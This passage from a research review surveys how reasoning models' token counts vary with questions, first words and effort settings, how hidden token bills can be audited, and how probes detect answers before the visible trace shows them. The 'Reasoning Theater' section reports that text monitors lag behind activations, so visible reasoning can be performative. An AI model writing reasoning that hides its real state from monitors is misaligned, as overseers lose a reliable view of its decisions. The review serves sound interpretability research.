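| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,461 | 419 | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,019 | 483 | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,348 | 683 | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 48 | 510 | 74.1% | 75.4% |

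The first word continues to affect the model hundreds of tokens later. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities when the reasoning began with "First" and when it began with "Okay", keeping the rest of the text the same. About 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference in probabilities, and the model also attended more to the first word at those positions. Blocking that attention at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in reasoning length by 51% to 96%.

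The effect was weaker on programming problems, where replacing "Okay" or "Alright" after 200 tokens shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%. All three models learned from R1's traces, so they may have picked up a pattern peculiar to R1, in which "Okay" introduces a wordier style.

In these models, the question alone cannot fix the length of the reasoning, because the randomly drawn first token can change it severalfold. The question still affects which first word is likely. Sheng and colleagues' vector may affect length partly by changing which first word the model draws. When they steered towards shorter reasoning, the score of "Alright" fell by 0.20, far more than the scores of "Hmm", "Oh" and "Wait". Neither group tested this connection.

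### What token counts should look like in a closed model

All of these results come from open models. The predictions below are unpublished inferences from those results. They cover the reasoning-token counts to expect from a closed model at a fixed effort setting.

If the question largely determines the length of the reasoning, token counts for the same question should cluster. A researcher who sends 50 questions 20 times each should find that the average counts of different questions vary much more than the counts for any one question. The clusters may still be loose. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each GSM8K question, an answer typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the others for that question, and by 58.7 tokens from a single typical length for all questions. Clustering would also be weak evidence that the model had planned the length, because a model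 that simply worked until it finished would produce it too.

Counts should also be predictable from the question alone. Variation between repeated runs of the same question limits how good the predictions can be. If 75% of the variance lies between questions, no predictor that uses only the question can have a correlation above √0.75, or about 0.87. The predictor should be compared with one that uses only the question's length and vocabulary, since these may account for half of its predictive power.

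Ishraq and colleagues predicted Qwen's reasoning lengths from other models' activations. An outsider could try the same with a closed model by giving the same questions to a small open model and training a probe on the open model's activations to predict the closed model's counts. Success would suggest that the two models find similar problems hard, but it would not show whether the closed model plans.

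A better test of planning would use an easy question that looks hard, such as a simple sum worded like an olympiad problem. If the question's apparent difficulty sets the length at the start, the model should keep reasoning after it finds the easy solution and use many more tokens than on the plain version. If the model adjusts the length as it works, the difference should be small. A model might also spend extra tokens checking for a trick, so a large difference would be less informative than a small one.

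The first-token effect also suggests that counts for one question may fall into two groups. According to Liu and colleagues, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) connects the opening tokens to two modes of reasoning that differ in length, one that proceeds in a straight line and one that backtracks. If a closed model enters one of these modes at random, a histogram of its counts should have two peaks.

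Two equally common groups with the same bell-shaped spread form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise they merge into one broad peak. On a natural logarithmic scale, centres at 1,461 and 419 tokens are about 1.25 apart, so the standard deviation within each group must be below about 0.62. Most runs would then have to fall within a factor of 1.9 of their group's centre.

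Two peaks could also come from two ways of solving the problem, such as the short and long routes on 66666. If so, the traces in the two peaks should differ in their answers, and the two peaks should disappear on questions with only one natural method. If the peaks depend on the opening word, they should instead recur across unrelated questions, with a similar ratio between their lengths. A single peak would not rule out the first-token effect, because a closed model might begin almost every trace with the same word.

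## What do token counts and effort settings show in closed models?

The reasoning-token count is the only direct figure that providers report about a closed model's hidden trace. If the question largely determines how long the model reasons, the effect should be visible in that count. Researchers have collected such counts since 2024, mostly while studying other things, such as cost, accuracy or human judgement.

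### What users can see and set

OpenAI, which bills reasoning tokens as output, advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer combined. If a response reaches the user's limit, the model stops, sometimes before it has written any of the answer. The token count from such a run is only a minimum, since the model might have gone on much longer.

OpenAI's effort levels are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though most models support only some of them. The range shifted upwards during 2026. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide ended at "xhigh". Among newer models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol accepts neither "none" nor "minimal".

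The amount of reasoning also varies within an effort level. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and reason more about complex ones, so reasoning length should vary somewhat with the question.

Two options can distort an experiment. OpenAI's "pro" mode bills for all the work behind an answer, so the billed total may not be the length of a single trace. Developers can also change the effort level partway through a conversation, but the response still reports the level in the original request.

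*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures how changing the effort setting affects GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of 200 programming, science and mathematics problems. The token counts below include the visible answer.

| Field | Tokens at medium | Tokens at xhigh | Ratio | Accuracy at medium | Accuracy at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1,739 | 4,501 | 2.6 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Science | 4,043 | 11,962 | 3.0 | 85.0% | 87.5% |
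| Mathematics | 6,723 | 19,115 | 2.8 | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Over the whole benchmark, the higher setting produced 180 right answers instead of 172. The mathematics problems took almost four times as many tokens as the programming ones, but raising the effort multiplied both token counts by a similar factor. Effort may therefore scale a length that otherwise depends on the problem. A single internal direction for length, like the one Sheng and colleagues found in open models, could have this effect. So could checking every step more often, and we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

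### How reliable are the counts?

Some reasoning token counts are rounded. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, found that OpenAI's o3 always reported reasoning tokens in multiples of 64. o4-mini may have done the same, since a sample response printed by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, lists 2,624 reasoning tokens, or 41 × 64.

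Rounding to blocks of 64 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 18 tokens (64/√12). In Davidson's experiment, o3 used 304 tokens on average with a standard deviation of 242, so rounding contributed less than 1% of the variance. Rounding matters more for short traces, where a change from 64 to 128 tokens looks like a doubling but the real change may be much smaller. It also leaves gaps in a histogram of the counts, which could make the distribution appear to have separate peaks. Davidson therefore spread o3's counts evenly within each block before testing the shape of their distribution.

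Different models also split text into tokens differently. When Du, Kang and colleagues ran several common tokenizers on one model's complete output, the counts differed by at most 10%. A difference that small can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at similar accuracy, but it could explain a gap of a few percent between two companies' models. Comparing a model only with itself avoids the problem.

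Unannounced changes to a model are harder to rule out. Announced changes can be large. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens with 84.5% accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 tokens with 83.0% accuracy. If a provider made a similar change without renaming the model, token counts from before and after it would not be comparable. Researchers can reduce this problem by interleaving runs from different conditions, so that a change affects all conditions equally.

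### Can an outsider check the number?

Users also have to trust that the provider counted the tokens correctly. Hidden reasoning can make up more than 90% of a model's output, and the provider earns more when the count is higher. Wang, Sun and colleagues propose an auditing system, PALACE, that estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the visible answer.

PALACE uses a small language model with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers first train it to predict reasoning lengths on general questions. They then train separate versions for mathematics, programming and medicine, with higher rewards for estimates closer to the true length. A second, simpler component identifies a question's field and selects the matching version. If the provider's figures are far above the estimates on many questions, the auditor has reason to be suspicious.

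The researchers tested PALACE on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it, whose tokens they could count themselves. They considered an estimate correct if it was within 33% of the true length.

| Field | PALACE, 1.5-billion-parameter version | Simple network using only the lengths of question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 68% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 27% |
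| Programming | 58% | 45% |
| Medicine | 60% | 45% |

Guessing 800 tokens for every general question would be right about half the time, because about 60% of those traces had between 500 and 1,100 tokens. This makes the high score on general questions less impressive. Mathematics is a better test because its trace lengths vary more, and there PALACE's estimates clearly improved from using the content of the question and answer.

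PALACE is more accurate on totals than on individual questions because the errors partly cancel out. Its estimate of the total was off by 5% to 8% in three of the fields and by 17% in medicine. It could probably expose a provider that doubled its counts, but not one that added 5%.

Nobody has shown that PALACE works on a closed API. It needs training examples from the provider that include the full reasoning, which providers withhold. The provider would also have to prove that the examples are typical of its service, since unusually long ones would make inflated bills look normal. For now, research on closed models relies on the reported counts. If these were all overstated by, say, 10%, comparisons between questions on one model would still hold, but an error that varied with the question would distort them.

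### Early results from o1 and GPT-5

The first tests used o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it simple text tasks, such as decoding a message whose letters had all been shifted by a fixed number of places. o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct output was improbable text, even though the decoding procedure was the same. The token count therefore depended on more than the number of steps a task requires. o1 may do more checking when the decoded text looks odd.

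Lin and colleagues (2025) tested o1 on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each person owns. The number of possible arrangements measures the size of each puzzle's search space. o1 used more hidden reasoning tokens on larger puzzles, but the count levelled off on the hardest ones.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5. They used 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, and compared GPT-5 with three open-weight models, two of which appear here:

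| Difficulty | GPT-5 tokens | GPT-5 accuracy | Qwen3 235B tokens | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 4,154 | 83.8% | 10,257 | 10,602 |
| Easy for people | 10,180 | 69.5% | 19,033 | 29,714 |
| Normal for people | 17,274 | 58.1% | 23,104 | 43,751 |
| Hard for people | 19,862 | 5.7% | 23,609 | 61,307 |

Between the last two levels, GPT-5's accuracy collapsed, but its token use rose by only 15%. Qwen3's token use levelled off even more, while Kimi K2 used 40% more tokens and still solved only 1% of the hard puzzles. Token use can therefore level off in open models too, but it doesn't in all reasoning models.

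### Moderation decisions by people and models

Puzzles make it hard to separate difficulty from the amount of work a solution needs. Davidson avoided part of this problem with a task that has no correct answer. He showed 1,854 people in the United States pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a policy on hateful conduct. Each person judged 15 pairs, and he timed their decisions. He then gave the same pairs to six reasoning models, including three closed ones: o3 at its highest effort setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro set to adjust its own amount of reasoning, and Grok 4, which had no effort setting.

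Davidson generated the posts from templates, varying the slur, the topic, the author's apparent race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur or neither contains one, a person or model has to look at other features of the posts.

| Participant | Extra time or tokens when both posts had the same slur level |
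|---|---|
| People | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% |
| o3 | 107% |
| Grok 4 | 222% |

The design supports a causal conclusion because Davidson varied the slurs independently of everything else in the posts. The inputs were almost the same length, so the models were not writing more just because the questions were longer. The models respond to how the two posts compare rather than to a single alarming word, since the same slur can appear in an easy pair or a hard one.

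For individual pairs, the closed models' token counts correlated only weakly with how long a person took (0.15 to 0.16). When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.88. Averaging over random groups of pairs did not raise the correlations. A single person's response time is very noisy, so the weak correlations for individual pairs don't mean the models' token counts are equally noisy.

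Davidson and two assistants also read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of cases with matching slurs and 78% of the others. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs matched. Gemini may therefore have used more tokens because it had more to compare, which would explain the extra length without a target set in advance. But the summaries are not the raw trace and may not show how Gemini reached its decision.

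### Spending less on the hardest problems

On OckBench, OpenAI's models also used more tokens on problems that fewer models could solve, across nine combinations of model and effort setting. On problems that almost no model solved, token use varied widely and was often high, so the models didn't reliably stop early.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, used about 20,000 tokens on nearly every problem, whatever its difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash was also steady until its length jumped to a limit of about 64,000 tokens on roughly the last quarter of the problems. These profiles may depend heavily on the setting, because the benchmark's main results must come from a different configuration. They list Gemini 3 Flash at an average of 1,615 tokens, but using 64,000 tokens on a quarter of the 200 problems would alone bring the average to 16,000.

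Du, Kang and colleagues chose OckBench's problems by first removing those that nearly every model or almost no model in a trial group could solve, then keeping the ones on which the models' token counts differed most. This makes differences between models easier to see, but probably also larger than they would be on ordinary problems.

The clearest evidence that models can spend less as problems get harder comes from Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 mathematical problems. Ten already have known solutions and form level 0. The researchers sorted the rest, all unsolved when they compiled the benchmark, into three levels. Known techniques might be enough for level 1, while a solution at level 3 would be a major breakthrough. The table shows the average output of three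 closed models at their highest effort, in thousands of tokens:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |

The decline is steeper among failed attempts, where Gemini's token use fell from 31,300 at level 0 to 19,900 at level 3, and Claude's from 101,700 to 73,900. Wang, Motwani and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that models give up sooner on very hard problems.

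They could check this only in open-weight models, whose traces are readable. DeepSeek V4 Pro used fewer tokens at level 3 than at level 0 and changed strategy more often per thousand tokens. In one trace it wrote that it was going to fail and then submitted a guess, similar to the resigned endings Cheng and colleagues saw in smaller models. But frequent changes of strategy are not enough to shorten a trace, since GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 also changed strategy more often on harder problems without using fewer tokens overall.

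The results for the closed models could have other explanations. The researchers assigned the levels by judgement, and a level may contain different kinds of problem. Some problems require a formula and others a large mathematical object, and these two kinds may take different amounts of reasoning for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Most models also attempted each problem only once.

In the same benchmark, wrong attempts were longer on average than right ones in every closed model with figures for both. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, averaged 39,900 tokens when wrong and 18,400 when right. This doesn't contradict the prediction for 66666 that runs reaching the right answer should be longer because they include the conversion to decimal. That prediction concerns repeated attempts at one problem, whereas the benchmark's average for wrong attempts comes mostly from harder problems.

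### Formal difficulty and token use

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models use more tokens on problems that are hard in a precise, formal sense. The models were open-weight, so the results don't directly concern closed models. But the test used token counts reported by the provider of a hosted API, so it would also work on a closed model.

Each problem lists conditions on variables that can be true or false, and the task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies them all. Verma built two families of problems that have no solution, expander formulas and ladder formulas. They have about the same number of variables and conditions but differ in how the conditions are connected. In a standard logical system, any proof that an expander formula has no solution must be extremely long, while ladder formulas have short proofs. Among the larger problems, a conventional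 solving program ran into up to 51 times as many dead ends on expander formulas as on ladder formulas.

Only one reasoning model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave enough usable answers. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it used a median of 8,385 on the formally hard family and 9,998 on the easy one. With larger problems and twice the limit, it used a median of 19,976 on the hard family and 17,889 on the easy one, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A third family, random formulas with no solution, was easy for the conventional program, but in the first test Nemotron reached the limit in all 28 of the attempts it answered on that family, and almost all of its answers were wrong.

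A model need not solve a problem the way the solving program does, so a problem that is hard for one can be easy for the other. For the same reason, if a closed model's token counts don't follow some outside measure of difficulty, a researcher can't conclude that they are unrelated to difficulty. The counts may follow how hard the problem is for the model, which the outside measure may not capture.

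### Splitting the variation in two

Almost all of these results compare different questions. The predictions from open models also concern repeated runs of the same question, so a researcher needs to separate the two kinds of variation. Suppose someone sends 20 questions to a closed model 10 times each, at one effort setting. Token counts have a long upper tail, so it is best to take their natural logarithms first. Each of the 200 values then has three parts:

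log(tokens) = overall average + effect of the question + effect of the run

The calculation starts with the variance of the 10 runs for each question. If these variances average 0.09, the standard deviation is 0.3, so a typical run is within a factor of about 1.35 of the centre for its question (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35).

Next come the 20 question averages. Suppose their variance is 0.369. Chance differences between runs account for a little of this, because each average comes from only 10 runs. Subtracting that contribution gives

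between-question variance = 0.369 − 0.09/10 = 0.36

The total variance is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, of which 80% lies between questions and 20% within them. With only 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure is wide, from about 68% to 90%. Adding questions would narrow the interval more than adding runs.

The between-question variance includes the effects of everything that depends on the question alone, such as its real difficulty, its apparent difficulty, its length and any plan the model makes after reading it. A high share doesn't show which of these is responsible. The share also depends on which questions the researcher chose. If all 20 were of similar difficulty and the between-question variance fell to 0.05, the share would drop to 36% even though the model behaved the same way.

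The within-question part of the variance reflects differences between runs, such as a lucky early idea, an expression of doubt or the first word of the trace. Its size alone can rule out some explanations. In the smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, changing the first word shortened the average trace from about 1,660 tokens to 620. If a closed model showed an equally large effect and half its runs began each way, the first word would add about 0.24 to the variance. A total within-question variance of 0.09 would rule that out, but it would still allow the same effect if the rarer opening appeared in no more than about one run in ten.

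### Which predictions about length hold up?

Davidson asked each model about each pair only once, so his data give only a minimum for the share of variance that lies between questions. Whether the slurs matched accounts for 15% to 20% of the variance in the logged counts of the three closed models (for o3, this includes a small adjustment for input length). Matching is a property of the question, so at least that much of the variance lies between questions. The true share could be far higher, but measuring it would require repeated runs.

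The results support the prediction that token counts depend on more than a question's length, but they don't show whether models estimate difficulty. They fit the finding from open models that activations contain information about a problem's difficulty, and they fit equally well with a model that makes no such estimate and reasons until it reaches a satisfactory answer. The larger token counts at higher effort also have two possible explanations, because the setting could lead a model to plan a longer trace or to require a higher level of certainty before stopping.

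The falling token counts in HorizonMath are evidence against the simple view that a model allots more tokens the harder a problem looks. The steering vectors of Sheng and colleagues had suggested such a pattern, since they grew longer from one level of competition mathematics to the next. Those problems were much easier than open research questions, so the pattern may hold only where the model has a reasonable chance of success. A model could also recognise a hopeless problem at the start and plan a short attempt, so the falling counts don't rule out planning in general.

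A new experiment could test whether a model plans a short attempt from the start or gives up along the way. A researcher could write pairs of problems that look equally hard, only one of which the model can solve, and set a token limit high enough that the model rarely reaches it. Both problems should take about the same number of tokens if the model decides how long to reason from appearance alone, but the counts should differ if it responds to progress. This design is an inference from the studies above, none of which tried it on a closed model.

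Davidson did not directly test the prediction of two groups of trace lengths. The first-word effect should produce two peaks among repeated runs of one question, and he did not collect such runs. His token counts for o3 and Grok 4 did not fit a single peak, and Gemini's result was borderline. But his data mix easy and hard pairs, and he notes that a single process applied to such a mixture could produce two peaks.

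The link between low confidence and long reasoning remains untested for the same reason. Wrong attempts on HorizonMath were longer, and models are probably less confident in wrong answers. But hard problems would produce both patterns even if confidence had no effect on length.

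## How early does a model settle on its answer?

A model that writes 10,000 reasoning tokens may have needed them all, or it may have settled on its answer after 500, and the token count alone doesn't show which. In open models, researchers can look for signs of the answer in the model's activations before it appears in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations show whether its answer is correct. They split traces from QwQ-32B and five R1 distillations wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" opened a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers trained small probes to predict that label from the activation at the end of the piece. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random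 right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most probes scored above 0.7, and the one for the 32-billion-parameter distillation scored above 0.9 on AIME problems.

Probes could also predict whether a piece's answer would be correct before the model had written that answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, probe accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. About 77% of the model's answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have done about as well as the probe at its peak. AUROC is a better guide because this imbalance doesn't inflate it, and it also rose as the answer approached.

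The model may already have written the same answer earlier in the trace. These traces contained about seven pieces each, and Cheng and colleagues found only one distinct answer in 87% of the traces they studied. Many of the probe's early predictions may therefore concern an answer the model was about to repeat. This makes the result weaker evidence that the model can tell, before it has a first answer, whether that answer will be right.

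### The answer, its correctness and whether it is final

A probe can predict which answer a model will give, whether that answer is correct, or whether the model will keep it. Suppose a model working on 66666 has just written "so that makes 20 bits" and will later correct itself to 19. A probe for the answer might output 20, a probe for correctness should output "wrong", and a probe for finality should output "not final". If the model were about to stop at 20, only the finality probe's output should change.

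Evidence that a model represents one kind of information is therefore not evidence that it represents the others. A model could represent that 20 is doubtful without representing 19 anywhere. It could also be fully settled on 20 even though 20 is wrong. The claim that a model "knows its answer early" is about the answer and whether it is final, and Zhang and colleagues did not probe for either.

### Recall questions and multi-step questions

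In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early they could predict a model's final answer, and whether someone reading the trace could have predicted it by then. They tested the full DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mainly requires recall, while GPQA Diamond usually requires several steps of reasoning.

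The researchers cut each trace at successive points and predicted the model's final choice in three ways. A probe used the activations up to the cut. Forcing the model to answer at the cut gave a probability for each option. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate one.

They used an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and predicts the answer from the weighted average of the activations. On R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe that read one token's activation was right 32% of the time, barely better than chance. R1 therefore seems to carry the information at particular tokens, which a probe has to find, rather than in the same readable form at every token.

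A more powerful probe might also compute some answers itself. As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, about chance. This check is weak, because a probe trained on random labels can't learn to answer questions, even if one trained on real labels could. Forced answering is better evidence because it uses the model's own output, and it was also accurate early in the MMLU traces.

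On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor was much less accurate at first and then caught up. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, in which the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods had low accuracy at first for R1 and improved together.

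To put a number on the difference, the researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed along the trace:

gap = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose the probe improves from 85% to 95% over a whole trace and the monitor from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so the gap is 0.40. The actual gaps were:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
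|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means only that the probe and the monitor improved at the same rate. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead would also have a gap of zero. The size of the gap also depends on the monitor, which was told to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. A monitor told to guess sooner would probably have lagged less. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they can't easily explain why R1's gap differed so much between the two. The difference is smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose text lagged behind its activations even on GPQA Diamond.

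Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. On MMLU, the best probes averaged 55% accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, 73% for the 32-billion one and 88% for the full R1. A larger model stores more of the facts in its weights, so it should need the trace less to answer the same question.

The probe's confidence can also be used to decide when to stop reasoning. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy when they stopped it at 95% confidence on MMLU, which saved 68% of tokens, and at 80% confidence on GPQA Diamond, which saved 50%.

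### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues looked for the point within each trace at which the model settles. They used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on two sets of mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. They used forced answering after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer, pᵢ. The *commitment boundary* i\* is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

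i\* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning, then 0.25, 0.30 and 0.85 after the first three sentences of a ten-sentence trace, and about 0.90 from then on. The third sentence adds 0.55, more than any other, so the boundary lies 30% of the way through.

Every trace has a largest increase, so the formula returns a boundary even if the model settles gradually. Scalena and colleagues therefore compared the two largest increases in each of 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b. The largest was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which supports the idea that this model settles suddenly.

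The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, the models sometimes had high confidence in a different answer and then dropped it. In gpt-oss-20b, traces where this happened were more than twice as long as the others, at 688 tokens against 306. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer but has little or no effect on it.

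They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5, then making the model answer. In one condition, they cut the trace off at the boundary and changed numbers in the remaining text. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer unchanged, corruption before the boundary | Answer unchanged, corruption after the boundary |
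|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more in this test, but the comparison is uneven. The model could still read the intact earlier solution when the later text was corrupted, but it had nothing else to rely on when the earlier text was corrupted. A fairer test would also corrupt the earlier numbers while leaving the later text in place. Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so that text had some influence too.

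In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a less orderly pattern. They altered the numbers in one reasoning step at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's final answer, once with the preceding steps intact and once with those altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21, so a step can score high even if altering it has little effect when the earlier steps are intact.

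More than 30% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces on MATH scored 0.005 or less, and some of the steps in which models checked their own work had almost no effect. But steps with large and small effects alternated throughout the traces, and later steps had more effect on average. This is hard to reconcile with a single point after which steps stop affecting the answer. Later steps may have more effect partly because they often state the answer, so a model forced to answer can copy it from them even if it had settled on that answer long before.

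*Drop the Act* (2026), which describes a way to train models to write less after they commit, notes that forced answering shows when a correct answer can be extracted, not whether the visible reasoning produced it. Scalena and colleagues point out that a model forced to answer may give an answer it would otherwise have reconsidered. The boundary therefore shows when the model's forced answer stops changing, which may be before the model would have stopped by itself.

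### Is backtracking genuine?

The two groups seem to disagree about backtracking. Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking and sudden realisations mostly reflect real uncertainty, but Scalena and colleagues conclude that models often keep hedging and rechecking when nothing they write will change the answer.

For the first conclusion, Boppana and colleagues selected the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident at every step. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the steps at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight. These made up 2.0% of steps in the confident responses and 4.5% in the others. In gpt-oss-120b the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Boppana and colleagues write in their summary that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but they also occurred in the confident responses, about half as often as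 in the others.

Comparing whole responses also can't show whether a particular "Wait" came with a change of mind. Boppana and colleagues therefore checked whether such steps occurred within ten steps of a 20% shift in the probe's confidence. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift, but this didn't hold on GPQA Diamond. The results also varied with the window and shift sizes used, and the researchers conclude that reconsiderations and confidence shifts are not consistently linked in time.

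Within each trace, Scalena and colleagues counted the sentences that had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. They found similar rates before and after the boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences on each side began with "but".

The later checks may still be useful, because researchers can find the boundary only in hindsight. If a late check had overturned the answer, confidence would probably have jumped at that point, and the boundary would have come after the check. Checks after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that happened to confirm the answer, but they are still useful if they would have caught a mistake.

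These results are mostly compatible. A model that is unsure may backtrack more often over a whole response, as the steering results of Cheng and colleagues also suggest, and still use the same words, such as "wait", to recheck an answer it has settled on. Hwang and colleagues call a "wait" that comes before the jump in the answer's probability a "rethink", and one that comes after it a "recall", as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Boppana and colleagues instructed their monitor to mark only real changes of course, so it probably skipped many of the recalls that a word count includes.

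However, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that when a language model labels revisions, its labels can show the opposite trend from human labels. The paper did not examine the labels in *Reasoning Theater*, but a difference between 2.0% and 4.5% of steps could be sensitive to how a judge applies its instructions.

Kou and colleagues also studied how models come to write "wait". In 17 of 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that did not use the word, it stayed almost absent even though accuracy rose sharply. But 13 of 14 such models picked it up when developers trained them on reasoning traces. A model can therefore learn to write "wait" by imitation, so how often the word appears is a poor measure of how much the model reconsiders.

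A model can still use an inherited word in response to a real mistake. Kou and colleagues gave models a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning on OLMo-3, an open model, made the presence of these words better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, but also made the words more likely to appear when nothing was wrong. That would produce both genuine corrections and many needless checks.

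### Difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning mainly to easy questions, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Much of this difference could come from which traces each study kept. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer the question correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removes the cases in which R1 appeared most performative, and leaving out the easiest questions will make the measured effect of difficulty smaller.

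The two groups also compared different things, so each study was better placed to detect the effect it reports. Boppana and colleagues used two main models and two sets of questions that differ greatly in difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues used three model families and four benchmarks that all require reasoning.

Their definitions also differ. Suppose a model writes "The answer is 19" a fifth of the way through its trace and spends the rest checking it. The monitor can detect the answer as early as the probe can, so Boppana and colleagues would find little performative reasoning. Scalena and colleagues would count the last four-fifths as epiphenomenal. By this second measure, a model family trained to check its work at length would have an early boundary even if its traces stated the answer as soon as the model settled on it.

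In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had committed to the right answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In the most common type of mismatch, 58% of all mismatches, the model kept writing after the internal estimate had stopped changing.

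They conclude that the benchmark matters more than the model, but their figures for single benchmarks suggest that the two interact. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was about 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B, but 13% for Gemma 3 27B. Averaging over benchmarks hides such differences. Their estimate also tracks only the right answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would look undecided. Models are wrong more often on harder benchmarks, so this could distort comparisons with easier ones.

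### Does the model use what a probe can read?

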